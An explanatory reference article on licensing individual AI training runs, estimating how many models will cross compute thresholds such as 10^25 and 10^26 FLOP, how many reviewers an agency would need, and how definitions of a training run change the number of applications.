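# Licensing AI training runs one by one: how many applications to expect and how many staff to review them

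## What does it mean to license AI training runs one by one?

Licensing AI training runs would require a developer to get a government's permission before training a large AI model. In the strictest version, the permission covers one named run, and the developer has to apply again for the next. Researchers proposed versions of the idea in 2023 and 2024, an advocacy group drafted it as model legislation in 2024, and a bill that reached the US Congress in September 2026 comes close to it.

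Whether such a regime could work depends partly on how many applications arrive and how many staff there are to review them. An agency with too few reviewers will either keep applicants waiting or approve applications without proper review. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warn that governments that underestimate the number of models above their thresholds may not build enough capacity to carry out their own rules.

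### Training runs and how to measure them

Current AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output a model produces for a given input. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous effort to set or change a model's parameters by computation, ending with the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the parameters that the developer keeps. This definition covers both the long first run on general data and fine-tuning, a later and usually much shorter run that adjusts a finished model. One released model can therefore result from many runs, so a licensing law has to specify which of them need a license.

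The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. For example, if 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40 percent of their peak, together they perform 4 × 10^18 per second. At that rate, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days (calculation for this reference). Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in the data that Kumar and Manning use, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

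A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the United States the usual figure is 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government, test their models by attacking them and secure the parameters against theft, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes. The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters in operations per second, which measures how fast a cluster can compute, not how much compute a particular run uses.

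A compute threshold is appealing because developers can work out in advance whether a run will exceed it, and nearly all of them are exempt. But it is a crude tool. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a 2024 critique by Hooker, who doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and expects such thresholds to go out of date quickly. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, by the figure Kumar and Manning cite, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year and adds to the agency's workload. A frontier-relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest run to date, rises with the frontier and avoids most of that increase.

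Most rules that apply when a training run crosses a threshold require notices, tests or security measures rather than permission. A license is the most demanding requirement a legislature could attach to a threshold.

### Individual licenses and general authorizations

An individual license permits one named training run after officials have reviewed it. A general authorization is standing permission for every run that meets published conditions, without individual review. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published a model bill that includes both, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would create a new federal agency and sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through it section by section.

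For a "high-concern" system, the developer would need a training permit for that particular system. The application would have to cover, among other things:

- the maximum capabilities the developer intends, and why they are safe;
- a theory that predicts how the capabilities will develop during training, with a plan to halt if the predictions fail;
- a ceiling on compute, and a schedule;
- protection against the model escaping, and against unauthorized access.

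Officials would score the application against published rubrics and weigh the applicant's resources and reputation. If the developer later wanted features that the original permit did not mention, it would have to apply again. Hardware, possession of the model's parameters and deployment would each need a separate permit in addition to the one for training, so a single model could require four applications before its first substantial update.

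By contrast, the bill's "medium-concern" tier is in effect a general authorization, because a developer that met its conditions could train without waiting for an official's decision. The tier would initially start at 10^24 FLOP in the final training run. The developer would have to register its plan, test the system every month, and stop and report if the system scored 80 percent or higher on any of a list of benchmarks.

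Individual licenses add work for an agency with every application, while most of the work under a general authorization is writing the conditions and catching those who break them. A hundred more runs under a general authorization may therefore add little. The model bill also has a simpler individual permit, a fast-track form of under two pages for uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. Mowshowitz doubts the list of uses, since a system's risk depends more on what it can do than on what its developer means to use it for. He worries more about whether officials would approve trivial changes quickly and save their attention for applications that carry new risk. An agency that managed this would need far fewer people than one that reviewed every application equally thoroughly.

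The bill's definitions also make the number of applications hard to predict. A system counts as high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is at or very near the frontier. Because capabilities become apparent during and after training, a developer below the frontier may not know at the outset whether its run needs a permit, and an agency could not count such cases in advance. The monthly tests are meant to catch these cases, but each one caught would add an unplanned application from a developer whose chips were idle.

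### Who has proposed it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes an early case for licenses at the training stage. It would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate. The paper distinguishes a license to deploy a model, which resembles licenses in other high-risk industries, from a license to develop one. The argument for also requiring a development license is that someone can steal or leak a model before its release, so a regulator that waits for the release may act too late.

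*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure. The developer first consults the regulator. If the project is at the frontier, both sides prepare for safe and secure training, which begins only once the regulator has approved the plan. After training, the developer must provide evidence of compliance. The regulator verifies it and then decides whether the model can be used in a specified environment, where monitoring continues. Officials therefore review such a project at least twice and keep its file open for as long as the model is in service.

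Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. Mowshowitz thought that charge routine, but he shared the concern about discretion because a developer could meet every written requirement and still not get its permit. He thought the agency needed the bill's provisions for hiring faster than usual and paying 150 percent of base pay in many posts. But he also pointed to a rule barring anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from senior positions. That rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge an application. The center's next version, the Responsible AI Act in its *Model Legislation* (2025), would make permits depend on audits by independent private firms. This would reduce the hours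 of work the government pays for, but the audits would still require people with the right skills.

A moratorium, meaning a halt on training above a stated limit, can also require licensing. If it allows exemptions, somebody has to judge each run for which a developer seeks one, which amounts to individual licensing. If it ends in regulation, a licensing office has to be ready on the day it ends. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 is of the second kind. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Developers could not train,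 modify or fine-tune such systems until the department had its safety rules in place and was fully staffed. The pause would therefore last longer if the department needed more reviewers or took longer to find them.

It is less clear what kind of permission would follow the pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a government authorization for companies to develop or distribute advanced models, and then an approval of each model before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as a permitting process that gives laboratories credentials to work on advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions only the approval before deployment. These readings imply very different workloads. For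 illustration, if five laboratories each start twenty runs a year above the threshold, the department would review a hundred applications a year if every run needs a license, but only five applications and then some renewals if each laboratory needs a credential.

The bill did not get out of committee that autumn, and the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

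Several competing proposals in Washington stop short of a license:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would oblige developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program and hand over code, data and parameters on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
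- Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to frontier models for testing but no power to withhold approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.
- A draft that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of very large harm, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out.

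These would need expert staff too, but nobody would have to finish a review before a run could start.

Few of these sources estimate how many applications to expect or how many staff to hire. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises "model review processes" without saying how many models the department would review or with how many people. The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate alongside its 2025 permit bill. The closest thing to a forecast of volume is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which asks developers to notify the government before a frontier run but not to obtain a license. It expects only a few companies to be capable of such runs in the coming years, each "only once or twice a year". If "a few" means five, that is five to ten notices a year (calculation for this reference),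 which a small office could handle. This figure counts only the largest runs.

### From applications to staff

The number of people a licensing office needs follows from an identity:

staff needed = applications per year × hours per application ÷ working hours per person per year

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses the same inputs in *Export Controls* (2025). It says an agency cannot plan its workforce without knowing which activities it performs, how often, and how long each one takes. The hours have to include everyone who works on an application. For example, when a US company applies to export sensitive technology, counting only staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would understate the work, because BIS shares the review with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each makes its own recommendation to approve the application, deny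 it or return it without action, and disagreements are escalated through a dispute process.

Suppose an office receives 100 applications a year, each application takes 300 staff-hours, and one person has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and administration. The office would need 100 × 300 ÷ 1,500 = 20 full-time reviewers (calculation for this reference, with invented inputs). At 30 hours per application, it would need two, and at 3,000 hours, 200. The whole licensing side of BIS had close to that number in fiscal year 2024, with 218 funded positions, but it handled tens of thousands of applications a year and also wrote regulations.

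The hours per application are the least known of the three inputs. Working hours per person are uncertain by perhaps a fifth. The number of applications is harder to estimate, mainly because one model can involve many runs, but there are forecasts of the number of models. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent interval for models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 spans a factor of three, and a legislature can reduce the number by raising the threshold. There is no comparable estimate for review hours. The documents that the model bill of 2024 would accept range from a two-page form to a theory of how a system's capabilities will emerge, and an official might spend an afternoon on the first and a team several months on the second. Even an established licensing office may not know how long its reviews take. BIS last assessed its activities and the time they take across the whole bureau in 2016, and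 the GAO found no mention of the resulting plan in BIS's budget requests after fiscal year 2017.

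## How many AI models cross each compute threshold in a year?

Two forecasts estimate how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Kumar and Manning published theirs in April 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models and their training compute, published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) in May. Each model whose main training run exceeds the threshold would need at least one license, so these counts are roughly the minimum number of applications. Experiments and models that are never released to the public would add to that number.

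To forecast the number of models, Kumar and Manning start with all the computing power available for AI and divide it up, while Epoch starts with the largest single training run and works down.

### Dividing up the total

Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI in each year to 2028, assign roughly 40 percent of it to training, and divide that share among models of different sizes.

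The third step depends on two numbers. The first is the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes to that year's largest model. For example, if a year's training totals 10^28 FLOP and the largest-model share is 15 percent, the largest model uses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The allocation gradient describes how training compute is spread over models of different sizes. Suppose an analyst lines up a year's models from smallest to largest and keeps a running total of the compute they used. Plotted against model size, with both axes logarithmic, the running total follows roughly a straight line, and the gradient is the slope of that line. As a formula:

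share of training compute used by models up to size m = (m ÷ size of largest model)^gradient

With a gradient of 1, models up to half the largest model's size together use half of all training compute, and models up to a tenth of its size use a tenth. With a lower gradient, small models use a larger share of the compute, and because each one needs little, there are many more of them.

At a gradient of exactly 1, the number of models between two sizes a and b has a simple form (derivation for this reference):

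number of models = ln(b ÷ a) ÷ largest-model share

With a largest-model share of 15 percent, every tenfold range of training compute contains about 15 models, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, and 2.3 divided by 0.15 is about 15. There are as many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as between 10^26 and 10^27, provided the largest model is above 10^27 FLOP.

In this formula, doubling total training compute doubles the size of every model, but a fixed threshold then catches only about five more models a year. Halving the largest-model share doubles the number of models in each tenfold range. The gradient matters little near the top and more further down. With a gradient of 0.9, the top three tenfold ranges contain about 15, 20 and 25 models, and with 1.1 they contain about 15, 12 and 10 (calculations for this reference, with a largest-model share of 15 percent). A forecast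 for a threshold close to the frontier therefore depends mainly on a guess about how far one developer outspends the rest.

### Working down from the largest run

Epoch AI calculates the size of each year's largest training run from the money spent on the computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For 2025, it starts with a cluster of about $3 billion and a run of 100 days. An H100 chip cost between $24,000 and $48,000, including its share of servers and networking. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, they perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (calculation for this reference). Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest run then grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because spending triples each year.

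To estimate the compute of the other models, Epoch takes the notable models of 2010 to 2024 and divides the compute of each by that of the largest training run at the time. The resulting histogram has a few models near the top and a long tail of smaller ones. Epoch adjusts the upper end of the histogram so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For each year, it projects the number of notable models, draws that many at random from the histogram, and counts those above the threshold.

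The histogram is the least reliable part of the forecast. Epoch found no clear trend in its shape, but it varies a lot from year to year, and using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. In the early years of the forecast, the count above 10^26 depends most on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030, when 10^26 is an ordinary size, the total number of models matters more. Chip efficiency and the length of runs hardly affect the result.

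Epoch also checked whether the world could power all this training. Its first version of the median scenario needed too much electricity in 2030, so Epoch cut the scenario's spending on the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. In the corrected scenario, all training runs together use about five times the compute of the largest one, which is a largest-model share of 20 percent in Kumar and Manning's terms. With that share, the formula above gives 11 or 12 models in the top tenfold range, and Epoch assumes 11 for 2030. The two methods therefore give similar counts at the top of the distribution, though they differ more on how quickly the largest model's compute grows.

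### The forecasts compared

Kumar and Manning's totals are cumulative, so they include every model that has ever crossed the threshold. A licensing office needs the number that cross in a single year, which is that year's total minus the previous year's.

| Threshold | Total by end of 2026 (median) | Total by end of 2027 (median) | Added in 2027 (calculation for this reference) | Total by end of 2028 (90% interval) |
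|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 117 | about 40 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 47 | about 23 | 45–148 |

Subtracting one year's median total from the next gives only an approximate count for the year, because the median outcome for 2026 need not be the same outcome as the median for 2027. It also gives no interval for the yearly count. The totals themselves are uncertain, since both intervals for 2028 start below the median for the end of 2027.

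In the figures for 2027, about 17 models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If about 17 more fall between 10^26 and 10^27, about six models would exceed 10^27 that year (calculation for this reference).

Epoch's totals for 10^26 are higher, and the gap widens quickly:

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch, conservative | Epoch, median | Epoch, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | | 10 | |
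| Start of 2027 | 24 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 | | 80 | |
| Start of 2030 | | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch's median therefore implies about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 50 in 2027, and nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029 (calculation for this reference). The 2027 figure is twice Kumar and Manning's. One likely reason is that the largest run is bigger in Epoch's median scenario, which leaves room for more models between it and 10^26 FLOP. With 15 models in each tenfold range of compute, Kumar and Manning's figures for 2027 fit a largest run of 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If Grok-3's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, the largest run reaches about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027 (calculations for this reference).

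The outer scenarios make different assumptions about spending and competition. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters already under construction, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the leader's training compute. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year come that close. Epoch thinks the aggressive scenario is plausible but unlikely, partly because training alone would need about 700 gigawatts, several times most projections for all AI data centers.

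The number of models also grows at higher thresholds, but later. Epoch expects the number above 10^27 FLOP to start rising about a year after the number above 10^26, and to pass 100 by 2030. The first models above 10^28 appear in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

Neither forecast accounts for licensing. Epoch notes that it did not model how regulation would affect the number of models. A developer facing a long review at 10^26 FLOP has an obvious reason to stop at 9 × 10^25.

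### Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds

The formula explains Kumar and Manning's finding that a fixed threshold catches more new models each year than the year before. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the gap between it and a fixed threshold widens by about two-thirds of a tenfold range each year. At 15 models per tenfold range, the office receives about ten more models each year than the year before (calculation for this reference), so the cumulative total grows faster every year.

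Raising the threshold once reduces the number of models above it only temporarily. A tenfold increase excludes the models between the old and new thresholds, about 15 a year, but growth at the frontier restores the count in about 18 months (calculation for this reference). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's numbers, that increase would cut the number of new models above the threshold in 2027 from about 40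 to about 23. Without periodic review, the count would return to 40 before the end of the decade.

Kumar and Manning also consider a frontier-relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Their median estimate is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Growth in total compute does not affect this count much because the largest run and the threshold grow with it, so the tenfold range between them contains about as many models as before.

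That stability depends on competition staying as it is. Epoch's forecast uses the same definition of "near the frontier" but gives lower numbers in its median scenario, which rises by 11 percent a year to reach 11 models in 2030. That implies about seven in 2026 (calculation for this reference), compared with a historical median of three a year. Epoch's aggressive scenario reaches 56. An office staffed for 15 applications a year could handle seven, but it would need several times as many people to handle 56.

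This rule keeps the workload steady, but it gradually lets powerful models out of the licensing system. A model that needed a license one year can be exempt two years later, although it is just as capable. Better algorithms make this worse, because they let developers get the same capability from less compute. Epoch cites estimates of this progress between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If the threshold also rises 4.5-fold a year, the largest exempt run grows 8- to 24-fold in a year, measured by the compute it would have needed with the previous year's algorithms (calculation for this reference). Legislators who worry about what models can do, and not only about who is in the lead, would have reason to accept the growing workload of a fixed threshold.

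A frontier-relative threshold is also hard to apply, because both the agency and any developer planning a run need to know the size of the largest run so far, and most leading developers no longer publish that information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the usual 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. An agency could do this by publishing a new threshold each year, based on confidential reports, which would give developers a fixed figure to plan with.

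### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI's newest published list of named models at or above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Epoch lists another 22 that it believes are smaller but cannot confidently rule out. The first of the 33 was GPT-4, in March 2023, so the average was about 15 a year. To reach Kumar and Manning's figure of 77 by the end of 2026, developers would have to add 44 in eighteen months, or about 29 a year (calculations for this reference). That is double the earlier pace, and roughly the increase that should occur at this stage if the threshold stays fixed.

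The forecasts look much less accurate at 10^26. Only two models on the list exceed that threshold, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch labels speculative. A later Epoch table adds xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That makes three models, whereas Epoch's median forecast was about 10 for the start of 2026, and Kumar and Manning's was 24 for the end of that year.

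But the known count has stopped being a useful test, because outsiders can no longer estimate the compute of most leading models, including the largest. Of 63 models in a table that Epoch AI published with its index of model capabilities, 50 have no figure for training compute. Only 2 of the 31 released in 2026 have one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, and both are below 10^25. No 2026 model in the group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has a figure (counts made for this reference). Nine of the 13 models with figures are below 10^25 and open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters. This makes their compute easier to work out.

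Some of those 50 would not add to the count of main training runs, because several are variants of one model, such as the standard, "Pro" and "mini" versions of GPT-5.4. Only about seven of the rest would need to be separate runs above 10^26 to bring the total from three to Epoch's figure of 10 for the start of 2026, though that would still be short of its figure of 30 for the start of 2027.

Where compute figures exist, they can be far off. In Epoch AI's database, the label "confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24, is just under the European threshold and is labeled "likely", so the true value could be ten times higher. The figure for Grok 4, the largest known run, is labeled "speculative", so that run might be below 10^26. For its list of models above 10^25, Epoch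 inferred the compute of many models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A licensing agency would have better data than Epoch, because developers know how much compute they use and the law could require them to report it. But the agency would have to set its budget before the first reports arrived.

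### Testing the assumptions instead

The assumptions behind the forecasts are easier to check than the outcomes, which are mostly hidden. Epoch tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds and missed by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. Those errors are small relative to a forecast of 235 models but large for an office that expects 20 applications a year. The test was also easier than the real task because Epoch extrapolated the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment.

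Existing chips could train far more models above 10^26 FLOP than the three known worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, four times as much as a year earlier, and that it used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, half of the year-end capacity could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days, or about 100 such runs in a year (calculation for this reference).

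However, most of that capacity does not go into the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares spending on final runs with other R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If Kumar and Manning's 40 percent for training also has to cover experiments, less compute is left for the models they count.

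Repeating the same steps with newer numbers shows how much this matters. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of 11 to 17 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate as before, 14 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. If 40 percent of that goes to training, and 15 percent of the training compute goes to the largest model, the largest run uses about 10^28 FLOP and about 31 models a year exceed 10^26. If only a quarter of the training compute goes to final runs, the largest run uses about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the count falls to about 22, so a fourfold reduction in compute lowers the number of models by less than a third (calculations for this reference, with a gradient of 1).

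Both versions predict a largest run at least five times the size of Grok 4. Either someone has completed such a run without disclosing its size, or developers now spread their compute over more and smaller runs than in the past. The second possibility would matter more to a licensing office, because when the largest model takes a smaller share of total compute, more models are of similar size, and the number above a threshold can rise even if the largest run gets no bigger.

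Total compute may also grow more slowly than the largest training runs have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs can grow faster than that only while the leading laboratories take a rising share of the world's chips or put more of their own chips into one run. If growth in the largest runs slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a fixed threshold would catch about six more models each year than the year before, compared with ten at 4.5-fold growth (calculation for this reference).

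### Models missing from the data

The forecasts cover mostly large, well-known models and miss most models far below the frontier. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch reported at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met its criteria for notability, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate and could be used in the projection. The actual number of models above that threshold was therefore about four times the number in the data. Epoch warns that its projections could be too low by that factor or more for thresholds two or three powers of ten below the frontier.

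By 2027, 10^25 will be about that far below the largest runs, but its forecast should probably be multiplied by a number closer to two than to four. Epoch counts a model as notable if, among other criteria, its development cost more than a million dollars. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, estimate that training at 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many models of that size fail this test. A run of 10^25 takes a hundred times as much compute and costs tens of millions at the same prices, so nearly every public model of that size should pass. The correction would then mainly need to account for notable models without compute estimates. At 10^23 there were 1.9 notable models for every one with an estimate, and among all notable models of 2023 the ratio was 1.6 (calculations for this reference).

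Epoch expected this shortage of compute estimates to ease. In its extrapolation, the number of notable models with estimates grows faster than the total, reaching 140 out of 155 by 2030. The missing figures for 2026 suggest that the shortage is not easing.

The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly once the frontier has passed it, as happened with 10^23. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first to exceed that threshold, in 2017. By the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above it, 42 of them from 2023 alone, and had found another 86 that might exceed it. Fourteen months later the count was at least 324. Some of that increase came from better searching, since Epoch had begun to scan news in 15 languages other than English.

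A licensing office would also have to search for models whose developers had not applied. Rahman and colleagues found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. They had more trouble with commercial products, particularly cybersecurity and business software, where the seller may have trained a large model itself or may be renting one from OpenAI. They could not count the large models that laboratories had trained but never announced.

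## How many training runs stand behind each released model?

Most of the training runs behind a released model are far too small to need a license at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a lower threshold would cover many of them. The number of applications also depends on whether the law treats further training of a finished model as a new run.

### From experiments to a finished model

Before a large run, a developer trains smaller models to test its data and design. If the error falls steadily from one size to the next, the developer can predict how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Developers often use the term "derisking runs" for experiments that prepare for a particular large run.

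Pretraining, the large run, can take months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5. With so many chips, some fail during the run, and the developer reloads the latest checkpoint and continues. If the error stops falling, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings.

Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can repeat post-training months later on the same base model (the model produced by pretraining) and release the result under a new name.

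Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training. Epoch thinks this is largely why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many tasks.

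Epoch also mentions an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pretraining, it would match pretraining in eight months (calculation for this reference). Epoch did not expect this growth to last much more than a year, but post-training runs on existing models may by now be large enough to cross a threshold on their own.

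Some large runs never lead to a release, and others lead to a different product from the one the developer intended. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

### What counts as one run

The US Commerce Department's draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) broadly defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The department proposed the rule in September 2024 under an executive order that has since been revoked. However, companies would have had to report a run only if it used more than 10^26 operations by itself. If a model had already been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, they would not have had to report a further run of 2 × 10^25. A developer could also try to split a long run into shorter ones, each below the threshold.

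The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They add up all the compute that goes into a model. The model begins with the large pretraining run, and everything its original developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that the original developer's later work never creates a new model.

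Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model creates a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It expects few companies to make modifications that large for now, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

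The guidelines also specify which compute counts toward the 10^25 threshold. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used to test the finished model, or for exploratory research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research before release. A licensing law meant to prevent theft or leaks before release could not copy that exemption, because a large experimental model can leak too.

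The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is broader than either approach. If the Act allowed exemptions, even a very small run on a covered system would need one.

OpenAI's releases show how much the definition matters. For the four quarters to March 2025, Epoch AI lists at least 12 released or announced models:

- four with large training runs of their own: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo;
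- five reasoning models, from o1-preview to an early o3, which Epoch presumes OpenAI built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini;
- at least three other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o, for searching the web, using a computer and generating images.

Epoch assumes that the reasoning models used 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute, and the updates 1 to 100 percent of GPT-4o's. The table applies three definitions to the 12 models. Its figures are calculations for this reference and assume that OpenAI built the "mini" reasoning models on GPT-4o mini and the others on GPT-4o.

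| Threshold | One license per base model | One license per run whose own compute exceeds the threshold | One license for every run on a model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2–3 | 2–9 | 8–9 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 | 4–12 | 12 |

The one model above 10^26 FLOP is GPT-4.5. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, Epoch's figures for its cluster and the length of its run imply 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP (calculation for this reference). GPT-4.5 is not among the three models known to exceed that threshold, probably because Epoch had better evidence about its cluster than about its FLOP.

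At the 10^26 threshold, the choice of definition made no difference to OpenAI's total that year, because the models it used for further training were all below that size. At the 10^25 threshold, the broadest definition requires about three or four times as many licenses as the narrowest. The same gap will appear at 10^26 as base models grow past that size.

A workable definition for licensing would treat all training of one set of parameters under one approved plan as a single run, including restarts and any post-training in the plan. If the developer later trained the model further, it would need a new license once the additional compute exceeded a third of the amount already licensed. This would extend the Commission's test to the original developer. A separate experiment would need a license only if it crossed the threshold on its own.

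Suppose a developer has a license for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then runs six rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this definition, it would have to apply again before the sixth round. It would need no new license under the European approach, and it would need six if every run on a covered model required one.

The weak point is the fraction, because a rule that ignores further training below a third of the original compute could miss large improvements in capability. In Epoch's illustration, post-training that uses a tenth of the pretraining compute replaces nine-tenths of the pretraining a model would otherwise need. Lowering the fraction to a tenth would catch more of these improvements, but in the same example the developer would have to apply before every second round (calculation for this reference, assuming each new license leaves the base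 figure almost unchanged).

### How much compute goes into final runs

Most of what developers spend on research and development (R&D) compute goes to something other than the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three developers:

| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
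|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

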